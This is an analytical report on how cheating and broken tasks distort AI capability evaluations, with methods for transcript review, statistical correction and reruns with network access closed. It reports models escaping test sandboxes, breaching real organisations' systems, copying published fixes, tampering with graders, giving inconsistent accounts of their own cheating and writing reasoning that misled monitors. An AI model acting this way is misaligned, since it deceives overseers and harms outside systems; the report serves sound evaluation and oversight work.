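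| Version of the task | Capable model passes | Weak model passes | Five failures favour the weak model by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 60% | 5% | 76 to 1 |
| Misleading prompt | 20% | 5% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 0% | 1 to 1 |

Both models always fail the unsolvable version, so even a thousand failures would not help to tell them apart. An evaluator unaware of the fault would still treat five failures as strong evidence that the model is weak. The misleading prompt at AISI is an intermediate case, because a solution existed but the agent had been told otherwise.

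Repeated attempts offer some protection against intermittent faults. Suppose a model solves a working task 30% of the time and gets 12 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@12, is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. If half the attempts are broken, pass@12 is still 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, while the plain success rate falls from 30% to 15%. If every attempt is broken, both are zero. Evaluators who look only at pass@12 can therefore easily overlook an intermittent fault, and they can also miss a permanent one.

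Evaluators can remove a task from the score if it was broken from the start. This is safer than dropping runs in which a model used a shortcut, because the fault does not depend on how the model performed. They should still report which task they removed, since the remaining tasks may be easier or test different skills.

Some faults appear only during a run. The internal research model's target shut down after 24 hours, which could only affect runs that were still unfinished by then. Suppose a model makes ten runs, solves the task in four of them within 24 hours and is still working on the other six when the target shuts down. Dropping those six gives a score of 100%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. The 40% is correct if the evaluators meant to measure what the model could do in 24 hours. If they meant to allow more time, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Anthropic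 does not say which limit Irregular intended, but the target appears to have shut down before the run was due to end.

Giving models a way to report a broken task would make such failures easier to identify. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where it found its target gone, with new instructions that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task within four turns every time, which would have let the evaluators record a broken run instead of a failure. When Anthropic started the replay later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, the model ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

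Making it easy for a model to declare a task impossible can also cause masking, because the model may do so when the task is hard but solvable. In Mythos 5's training, Anthropic found that the model had argued itself into declaring a task impossible in 18.6% of the episodes that an automatic classifier had marked as biased reasoning. Evaluators would therefore need to check each such claim, for example by running a known solution against the same target.

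Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before a run that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding similar checks. A check at the start would have caught AISI's impossible task, but not a target that shut down a day later or one that the model accidentally cut off. Evaluators therefore also need a record of whether the target stayed available.

### Cases in which the model got the answer

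The risk of inflated results is clearest in incidents where a model obtained the answer itself. In a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview, a faulty setup exposed the flag, and the model retrieved it without solving the challenge as designed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had left an isolated environment during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber ability, and taken solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

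A pass based on those solutions would not show that a model could solve the ExploitGym tasks. But the way the models got the solutions is also evidence of ability, and OpenAI concluded that the models could carry out complex attacks in real-world settings. Marking the affected runs as failures would correct the benchmark score, but evaluators who did nothing else would still underestimate the models. A safety assessment should therefore record the incident separately from the score.

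### Whether anyone corrected a score

None of the incident accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI includes a corrected score. They deal mainly with harm to outsiders, the models' behaviour and the security of the tests. AISI says it is auditing past evaluations for comparable behaviour, and Anthropic has searched further transcripts without finding other incidents as severe. These searches do not amount to recalculating results, because the severity of a model's behaviour does not determine whether the run's score is correct.

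The missing correction matters most for AISI's Mythos 5 results, where up to 21 points are in question. A useful correction would require the number of runs per scenario, the recorded result of each affected run, the point at which the model left the intended route, and whether the target was working at that point. Evaluators already hold most of this information. OpenAI's earlier report on deep research gave success rates with and without the affected attempts, which shows that a developer can publish such figures.

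### Rates and alternative outcomes

Case reports do not show how common unintended access is. Irregular reports a rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, while AISI reports about 1 in 12 runs, more than 800 times as high. Irregular's figure covers a large number of simulations, in which most models stayed inside the network. AISI's comes from two difficult ranges with open internet access and some faulty prompts. Both count only actions that someone considered serious enough to classify as an incident, so neither measures the share of runs in which a model used something it shouldn't have had.

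Rates were even higher in deliberate attempts to reproduce the incidents. Anthropic built simulated tasks that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rates for two newer models were 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary tests, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke such behaviour. They are useful for comparing models under pressure, but not for estimating how many past scores are wrong.

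A single transcript also shows only one way a run could have gone. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic first presented as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, the model backed down in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky. A run in which a model found or missed a shortcut may be just as unrepresentative.

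Replays can show how a small change affects the next few steps. Mythos 5 stopped its out-of-scope activity in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task's scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that a clearer prompt at the start of a long run might have had a limited effect. The replays don't show whether the model would have gone on to capture the flag, because it could stop attacking a real company and still fail the simulated task. In the longer replays, another Claude model also made up the computer systems' responses, so these replays can't establish whether an attack would have worked on the real test machine.

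## Searching stored transcripts and network logs for affected runs

Evaluators usually keep the transcript of every run, so they can look for unintended access long after a test. This search can provide two quantities in the error formula: the share of runs that are affected (c) and how often those runs passed (s). The main difficulty is the volume of text. One set of AISI's cyber tests produced thousands of transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. Evaluators therefore have language models read most of the transcripts, and people check what the models flag.

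### How an automated review works

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system. For each benchmark, CAISI first writes a rubric that lists the known ways of cheating and gives examples of what does and does not count. The rubric also has an "other" category for methods nobody anticipated and a separate label for cheating that led directly to a pass.

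The software sends three different language models the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, such as the official bug fix or a write-up of the hacking challenge. Each model returns the categories that apply, a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counts a detection if the three confidence scores average at least 5. People checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it.

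CAISI added some of these inputs after early versions made mistakes. The reviewing models struggled to tell whether a run had passed when they didn't have the original score. Without the intended solution, they flagged legitimate passes, particularly on capture-the-flag tasks, where designers hide flags in many different ways. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms.

CAISI first made its reviewing models deliberately oversensitive, for example by asking them to flag any internet search or any pass that differed from the expected solution. Staff read the flagged transcripts, narrowed the rubric and repeated the process. Starting broad makes sense because staff can discard false alarms but won't read transcripts that the models fail to flag. Staff also used disagreements between the models to find unclear rules, and kept their own labels to test later versions of the rubric.

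In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a finished automated reviewer against human labels, including labels for runs it did not flag. When they built one to find refusals in cyber tests, a keyword search for words such as "sorry" missed many, but a language model agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 400 samples. Unintended access is probably harder to detect, because a model that refuses usually says so, often repeatedly, while looking up an answer can take a single command among thousands.

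Dubois and colleagues warn that models reviewing long transcripts may overlook something in the middle, report things that are not there, or start solving the task themselves. They suggest splitting transcripts into parts and requiring the reviewer to cite the relevant passage. AISI also got more reliable results by checking one message at a time. But the reviewer still needs the task's instructions with each part, because a command that downloads a web page may look harmless without the rule that forbids it.

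Their guide also mentions removing incomplete runs before the analysis. That may suit a study of refusals, but it could remove the evidence in a search for unintended access. For example, two of the runs Anthropic reported ended because the model ran out of time or tokens.

### Tracing where the flag came from

Capture-the-flag tasks allow a simpler check, because evaluators know the exact string the model has to find. They can search the transcript for the first message containing the flag and read the command that produced it. In the MOTP task, for example, the real flag should first appear in a reply from the target server. If it first appears in a downloaded web page or a configuration file, the model did not get it by the intended route.

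In one transcript that CAISI published, GPT-5 downloaded online walkthroughs and searched them for "HTB", which matches the flag's format. The search returned the flag, and the model submitted it in its next turn. The source of a flag is harder to establish if no tool output contains it before the model submits it, because the model may have guessed it, remembered it from training or worked it out legitimately from other information.

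Tracing the flag takes little effort and doesn't require a language model's judgment, but it misses help that doesn't include the flag. A model can follow a walkthrough that omits the flag and then take the flag from the target server. The trace looks normal even though the model used someone else's solution, so evaluators also have to search for visits to pages about the same challenge.

Network logs list the connections that the test machines made, so they can reveal an open connection in a test that was supposed to be closed, even if nobody thought to look for one in the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. However, a connection's destination does not always show what the model used it for. For example, o3 sometimes got finished fixes for SWE-bench Verified through an ordinary package installer, which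 could look like permitted software installation in a network log.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool calls | What the model did and what it got back | Output that the software cut off, or work by another agent with a separate log |
| Written reasoning | Why the model says it chose an action | Actions the model took without writing about them |
| Network log | Connections, including unexpected ones | What the model did with a page, and answers already on the test machine |
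| Test files and settings | Answers left within the model's reach | Whether the model opened them |

The instructions given to a model can also contain answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent program supplied with a customer-service benchmark included test questions among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this through automated log analysis after running the agent, and they removed its results. A search of the model's actions alone would have missed the problem, because the model had not looked anything up.

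Comparing separately kept records helps protect against gaps or errors in one of them. Agents altered some records in the ExploitGym runs, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators did not see them successfully edit the source of the transcripts.

### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, using AI agents to search the 141,006 runs, and identified three incidents the next day. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found the runs that this search had missed, including the one from the fourth incident. If the reviewing models never received those transcripts, using better models would not have helped.

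Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Cost is a good reason to search in two stages. AISI paid about £30 to have a language model check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that price, checking all 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts would cost about £160 million, while checking the 9.2 million selected by the first scan would cost about £3 million. Many of Anthropic's transcripts were probably shorter, and language models have become cheaper, but the first scan still reduces the number to check by a factor of about 50.

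Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search works. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The first search had found three of the four, so they may be easier to detect than incidents that nobody has noticed. A scan for web addresses would also probably miss answers left in local files.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

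Hamin and Edelman report passes due to solution contamination in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. They also report passes due to grader gaming in 4.8% of logs from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. AISI's rates are much higher, at 7.8% to 14.1%, and Anthropic's and Irregular's are far lower, but the organisations counted different things.

| Source | What it counted | Cases | Runs examined | Rate |
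|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Passes using flags or walkthroughs found online | 4 | About 1,300, implied by the rate | 0.3% |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Passes using a later version of the code | 2 | About 2,490 | 0.1% |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | Passes without the specified vulnerability | Not given | Several models on 15 tasks | 4.8% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | 37 to 67 per model | 475 per model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
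| Anthropic, first review | Runs with unauthorised access to real organisations' systems | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Irregular | Incidents outside the simulation | Not given | Advanced simulations | Below 0.01% |

Models can try to cheat often but rarely pass by cheating. If models try to cheat in 10% of runs and 3% of those attempts lead to a pass, then 0.3% of runs are passes due to cheating. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench and CVE-Bench, for example, some models edited their own copy of the target's source code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target.

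Breaches of real systems are rarer still, because a model can look up an answer without breaking into anything. Most runs with a breach may also be failures, as in Anthropic's cases. The seventh run that Anthropic reported does not belong with the six in the table, because it came from outside the original 141,006 runs.

The overall rates also average over differences between models and tasks. Three of the four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 and one from o3, while CAISI found none for the other models it examined. On SWE-bench Verified, both cases came from o3, which attempted 498 tasks once each, so its rate was 0.4%. The CVE-Bench passes were concentrated in a few tasks with loopholes that several models found. Repairing those tasks would be more useful than subtracting 4.8 points from every model's score.

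AISI's rates for individual models come from one of its charts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs. With that many runs, chance would not easily explain the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, though it could easily explain differences of one or two points.

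The attempts included online searches for solutions, attacks on systems other than the test's target and efforts to get the answer from the evaluation software. Some attempts may have gained no access, so AISI's rates cannot simply be used as c in the error formula.

To find out how much a score could have changed, evaluators need to separate the cases by whether the run succeeded or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend doing this first, because cheating that happens almost entirely in failed runs is not a major source of inflation. Evaluators can then compare success rates with and without the behaviour. In the earlier 40-run example, the rates are 67% with it and 52% without, a ratio of about 1.3. Kirgis and colleagues advise against drawing causal conclusions from such a comparison without an experiment.

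### Faults that make scores too low

The same records can show when a model scored badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. AISI demonstrated this in an earlier study of 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models from two developers, labelled A and B, attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times.

The clearest problem involved a model labelled B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It usually submitted these refusals through the tool meant for flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted. For example, a model that refuses 30% of attempts and passes 20% of all attempts passes about 29% of those it does not refuse. Its true ability could be higher or lower than 29%, depending on which tasks it refused.

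Other models started a task and then gave up. Some said the task was impossible, asked a nonexistent user for help or wrote long farewell messages instead of using their tools. Three of them called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the software expected one in almost every message. AISI thought different prompts might raise this rate, but did not test whether they would raise the scores.

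This study was much better suited to finding masking than inflation. Staff read transcripts of failed runs by hand, and the automated scans did not cover tool calls or written reasoning, so a model that looked up a flag and passed could have gone unnoticed. AISI did check for runs with fewer than two messages from the model, which might indicate a lucky guess or broken scoring, and found none.

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading unusually short successful runs, since they may contain a shortcut. Short length is useful for choosing transcripts to read, but it is weak evidence of cheating. In AISI's study, runs with fewer than 100 messages tended to succeed, partly because a run ended as soon as the model submitted the correct flag.

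Results from many models can also help identify broken tasks. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks that more capable agents failed more often. They applied this method to a customer-service benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. If the excluded tasks were otherwise as hard as the rest, their faults cut the agents' average score almost in half, but they may also have been harder.

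### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

As an alternative to searching thousands of messages, AISI asked models whether they had cheated, but the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview each called their behaviour acceptable in some answers and unacceptable in others.

The wording of the question can also affect a model's answer. In Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that an outside observer would not see its answers. Reviewers can still use an admission to find the right part of a transcript, but a denial is not good evidence that nothing happened.

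Written reasoning has similar limits. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of the cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it writes before each step. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Even when a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, the model sometimes took the action anyway.

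A model's written reasoning can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic made a similar mistake in its July report and later said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had written.

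Reviewers can reduce this problem by judging the actions and tool outputs before reading the model's explanation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. This suggests that a reviewer might also do better without the model's reasoning, at least on a first reading.

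Missing reasoning can distort comparisons between models. AISI's automated monitor read both reasoning and actions, so it had less evidence for models whose full reasoning AISI could not see. This may partly explain the relatively low rate for Opus 4.7, but it can't explain why GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, since AISI could not see that model's full reasoning either.

### Correcting for reviewer errors

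An automated reviewer can miss affected runs and flag unaffected ones. Its sensitivity is the share of affected runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected runs that it leaves unflagged. Evaluators can estimate both by comparing its flags with human labels.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a standard correction from medical testing. Let f be the share of runs that the reviewer flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged runs consist of correctly flagged affected runs and wrongly flagged unaffected ones:

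f = Se × c + (1 − Sp)(1 − c)

Solving this for the true share of affected runs gives:

c = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a reviewer flags 12% of runs and has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The estimated share of affected runs is (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 12.8%. In 1,000 runs, about 128 would be affected. The reviewer would flag 103 of them, miss 25 and wrongly flag 17 others. The corrected rate is close to the flagged rate because the two kinds of error almost cancel out.

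*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected results are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. This reviewer's wrong flags and misses cancel out when about 9% of runs are affected. Below that rate, it wrongly flags more runs than it misses.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed attempts, but this holds only if false alarms do not outnumber misses. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how often it missed known examples. With a hypothetical sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98%, correcting for both kinds of error would raise the highest rate from 14.1% to 15.5% but reduce the lowest from 7.8% to 7.4%. The reported rates could therefore be slightly too high as well as too low.

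The correction adds uncertainty, because evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. If they label m₁ affected and m₀ unaffected runs, and the reviewer then examines n runs, the approximate variance of the estimate is:

[f(1 − f)/n + c²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − c)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the evaluators in the same 475-run example tested the reviewer on 50 affected and 100 unaffected runs. The 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be roughly 8% to 18%. If they knew sensitivity and specificity exactly, the margin would be less than 4 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, so labelling more unaffected runs would help more than labelling more affected ones. Lee and colleagues use this kind of calculation to decide which labels to collect.

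The labels also have to apply to the same unit the evaluators are counting, whether actions or runs. A reviewer that wrongly flags 0.1% of individual actions would flag about 63% of clean runs that contain 1,000 actions each. The reviewer's accuracy may also change with a new model or task, especially if the new model uses shortcuts that were not in the labelled examples.

### Why rare events need human confirmation

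When affected runs are rare, even a low false positive rate can exceed the share of runs that are affected. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are affected, and the reviewer again has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It correctly flags 8 runs and wrongly flags about 200, so only about 4% of the runs it flags are affected.

The formula would give the right answer, 0.1%, if the evaluators knew the specificity exactly. But an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity would change the estimate by about 0.13 points, which is more than the true rate. They would need tens of thousands of labelled runs to measure specificity that precisely, so reading the 208 flagged transcripts is much easier.

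Edwards and colleagues give a real example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. After correction, the estimated rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the result was compatible with no infections. Much of the uncertainty arose because the researchers had estimated the test's specificity from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

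The correction can give a negative rate if the reviewer flags fewer runs than its assumed false-alarm rate would predict. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used a classifier with 96.8% specificity and set negative corrected rates to zero. The estimate was therefore zero whenever the flagged share was below 3.2%, even if some of the detections were real. In a search for affected runs, an estimate of zero would not justify ignoring a transcript in which a model plainly downloads the flag.

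False alarms are particularly likely in cyber tests because, as Irregular notes, most existing monitoring tools flag the attacks that models are supposed to carry out. The incidents Irregular was looking for were also rare and usually occurred hundreds of turns into a run. A human reviewer who knows the test's design can check whether an attack was aimed at the intended target.

Having people check flagged runs removes most false alarms but does not find the cases the tool missed. Once every flagged run has been checked, evaluators can estimate the true rate by dividing the confirmed rate by the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags. CAISI confirmed four passes due to solution contamination on Cybench but did not report its tool's sensitivity. The true number would be about five (0.4% of runs) if the tool caught 80% of such passes, or about 20 (1.5%) if it caught 20%.

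### What finding no cases proves

A search that finds nothing can rule out high rates but not low ones. If a share c of runs is affected and the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs is affected is (1 − c)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on c of about 3/n. If evaluators find no cases in 300 runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

This assumes that the reviewer finds every case. If its sensitivity, the share of cases it finds, is Se, the limit becomes about 3/(n × Se). For 300 runs, that is 1.25% with 80% sensitivity and 5% with 20% sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a reviewing model that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in customer-service conversations. In one part of the study the model flagged nothing, and the paper rightly treats that result as almost no information about the true rate.

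Evaluators can estimate more directly how many affected runs the reviewer missed by reading a random sample of the runs it did not flag. Suppose it flags 57 of 475 runs, and people read 100 of the remaining 418 without finding an affected one. Then at most about 3% of the unflagged runs, or around 12, are likely to be affected. Even if all of those had the wrong result, the overall score would change by no more than about 2.6 percentage points. Evaluators can use this figure as a reasonable allowance for undetected cases when they calculate the bounds on a score.

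Repeated runs of the same tasks provide weaker evidence about each task than the total number of runs suggests. Dubois and colleagues ran the 40 Cybench tasks ten times each. If a search of those 400 runs found no unintended access, the 3/n rule would put the overall rate below 0.75%. But a leaked answer usually affects only one task, and ten clean runs of that task rule out only rates above about 26%. A model that looks up the answer in one run out of five on average could still produce ten clean runs.

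Finding no affected runs among old ones is also weak evidence that a new model's runs will be unaffected. CAISI would have found no looked-up answers on Cybench if it had searched only the runs of models older than o3. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the search whenever they test a new model, even if the tasks and network settings have not changed.

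## Repeating tests with access closed and rescoring the same runs

Transcripts show what a model did with unintended access, but not how well it would have scored without that access. To estimate this, evaluators can rerun the same model on the same tasks with the access removed. This is the strongest check they have, because it measures the effect on the score directly, including any effect from lookups that reviewers missed. However, closing the network usually removes other resources along with the answers.

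### Open, limited and closed access

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks with open internet access, 52% when it can reach only package registries and a few approved sites, and 41% with no network at all. Someone comparing only the highest and lowest figures might attribute the full 19-point drop to the loss of looked-up answers.

The approved list leaves out sites with walkthroughs and flags, but it also leaves out most of the tutorials, forum posts and tools that a real attacker could use. Losing either kind of material could contribute to the 8-point gap between 60% and 52%. Transcripts help separate the two effects. If the model passed with a found answer in 5% of its open runs, found answers explain at most 5 of the 8 points, and the rest comes from ordinary help or chance.

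The 11 points between 52% and 41% are more likely to reflect missing tools. A model that can't install a library or read its documentation may fail a task it understands. Evaluators can check this by putting the usual packages and manuals on the test machine and repeating the closed runs. If the score rises to 50%, missing software explains most of the gap. If it stays at 41%, they should look at what the model got from the approved sites. A package registry can supply an answer, as it did when o3 downloaded finished fixes in CAISI's coding tests.

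A small gap can also be misleading, because answers found in some runs may cancel out time lost to dead ends in others.

The 8-point gap could also be due to chance if there are too few runs. With 200 independent runs at each level of access, the 95% margin of error on the gap is almost 10 points. With 1,000 runs, it is about 4 points. Using the same tasks at every level makes the comparison more precise, because evaluators can count how many tasks changed from pass to fail and how many changed from fail to pass.

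CAISI now uses two of these levels, closed access for coding tests and limited access for cyber tests. It chose them by weighing the legitimate internet use it had seen against the risk of cheating.

CAISI has not published scores for the same models under its old and new rules, so the effect of the change is unknown. It plans to keep monitoring which sites models try to reach. This is an easy way to check whether the approved list is too short, because a model that repeatedly requests a blocked manual may be failing because it can't read it.

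### Question sets with answers on the web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on public question sets. It counted a question as affected if the agent had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, about 3.4% of questions were affected.

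The researchers first compared accuracy on affected and unaffected questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent Sonar Deep Research did 20 points better on the affected ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, affected questions showed no advantage. But the affected questions might have been easier or harder than the others, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that had not appeared in the first comparison.

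Even if that fall was 15 percentage points, it would lower the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point, because few questions were affected. But turning search off altogether cut Sonar Deep Research's score to roughly a third. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from sources other than the copies on Hugging Face, though some may have come from copies on other sites.

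To investigate that, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, which cannot contain copies of it. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. This intermediate condition is useful for any test with a known release date, but it is imperfect because Perplexity's information about page dates was incomplete and the limit also excludes legitimate information on newer pages.

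The difference between a model's scores with and without web access is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model found the answers online. In data from Wang and colleagues, web search raised Tongyi Deep Research's score by similar amounts on two medical exams, from 72.5% to 87.3% on MedMCQA and from 28.5% to 40.6% on the harder MedXpertQA. The agent retrieved the answers to 24% of the MedMCQA questions, enough to explain the whole gain. On MedXpertQA it retrieved only 1% of the answers, so at least 11 of the 12 points must have come from something else, unless the researchers' detector missed most of the leaks.

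Frequent lookups can also have little effect on scores. On the medical exam where Gemini Deep Research had found the answers to 60 of 100 questions, it scored 99% with search and 97% without. It could answer nearly every question without search, so lookups could barely inflate its score.

### Coding benchmarks after the git-history leak

Every bug in SWE-bench and its successors already has a fix, and users found that the version history supplied with some tasks included that fix. Because SWE-bench publishes the logs of leaderboard entries, users could check which models had looked at the fixes.

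Newer models used such leaks much more than the models in the runs that CAISI searched. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain removed the version history and limited network access to package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

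An automated audit of the Opus 4.8 runs found that 63% of the passes had retrieved the existing fix. These results make it possible to test the three ways of scoring affected runs against an actual repeat:

| Treatment of the Opus 4.8 runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as recorded | 87% |
| Mark affected runs as failures | 32% |
| Drop affected runs | At least 75% |
| Repeat with restricted access | 73% |

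The score after dropping the affected runs is a minimum because the audit found online lookups in 57% of runs and history searches in 9%, and the two groups may overlap. If the audit was accurate, marking the affected runs as failures would have made the score about 40 points too low, a much larger error than the one from leaving the score uncorrected. The model usually copied fixes for bugs it could have fixed itself.

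Restricting access also changed comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set covering several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access and by 6 with restricted access, both at maximum effort, so more than half of the apparent progress was due to access. Jain adds that the gap between open and restricted scores depends on the prompt, and that models tried more shortcuts when told to keep working without stopping. A gap measured with one prompt therefore can't be used as a fixed correction for that model's other scores.

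*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check. A leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks again. Some of the 114 failures may be due to chance, because a model that passes a task once can fail it the next time under identical conditions. Repeating the runs with GitHub accessible would show how many.

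They also cite a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which counted changes in both directions after blocking the leaks. For one model, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the blocking probably caused roughly 170 of the new failures.

Scores can still be inflated after network access is closed, because agents may game the grader instead. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that could no longer download a fix tampered with software on the test machine, which could earn a pass without a real solution. The team now applies each agent's changes to a clean copy of the task before scoring them.

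The new version also repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. This makes it a better test, but comparing its scores with the old ones isn't a sound way to estimate inflation, because both the tasks and the access changed.

### Rerunning only the affected questions

Some tests cannot be run without web access. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether a model can find obscure information online. Evaluators can still block the pages that give away the answers and repeat the affected questions.

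Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records two corrections of this kind, which Anthropic made in March 2026 after improving its cheating detection. In a version of the test where several copies of the model worked together, the new detector flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those questions. The model got 8 right again, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

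For the single-model version, the detector flagged three more questions. Anthropic marked them wrong without repeating them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections lowered the scores by 0.24 points, but only the multi-agent repeat measured what the model could do without the leaks. If Anthropic had marked all 11 questions wrong in the multi-agent test, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points.

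This method takes little extra work, and evaluators can use it whenever few runs are affected. Its accuracy depends on the detector, though, since any case the detector misses keeps its original score. Anthropic's earlier detector missed all 14 of these cases. Repeating only passes also biases the results slightly downward, because a lucky pass may fail the second time, while unlucky failures are never repeated.

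### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

Most of these comparisons concern coding or general knowledge. The closest equivalent for a dangerous capability is OpenAI's test of its deep research agent on hacking challenges. The agent's success rates without browsing roughly matched those after OpenAI dropped the affected attempts, which implies that, without browsing, the affected attempts would have succeeded about as often as the others. This gives a rough estimate of p, the success rate that affected runs would have had by the intended route, to compare with the coding and search results.

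| Test | Estimated success without the found answer |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, model tested by Dan and colleagues | 68% |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 73% |
| High-school hacking challenges, deep research | 59% |
| Collegiate hacking challenges, deep research | 39% |
| Professional hacking challenges, deep research | 18% |

In both the coding and search results, about 70% of looked-up passes were genuine, meaning the model would have passed without the lookup. The share was that high because those models were good at the tasks, and it won't hold for every test. Deep research was weak at professional hacking challenges, so most of the flags it looked up were for challenges it would otherwise have failed. The same lookup rate inflates scores much more when a model is working beyond its ability, as is often the case when testing whether it has reached a new capability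 threshold.

The size of a score gap measured on coding tests does not apply to cyber tests. Every SWE-bench task has a published solution, while a privately built cyber range may have none. Models also have more legitimate uses for the network in cyber tests, so a 14-point drop after closing it could come mostly from the loss of tools.

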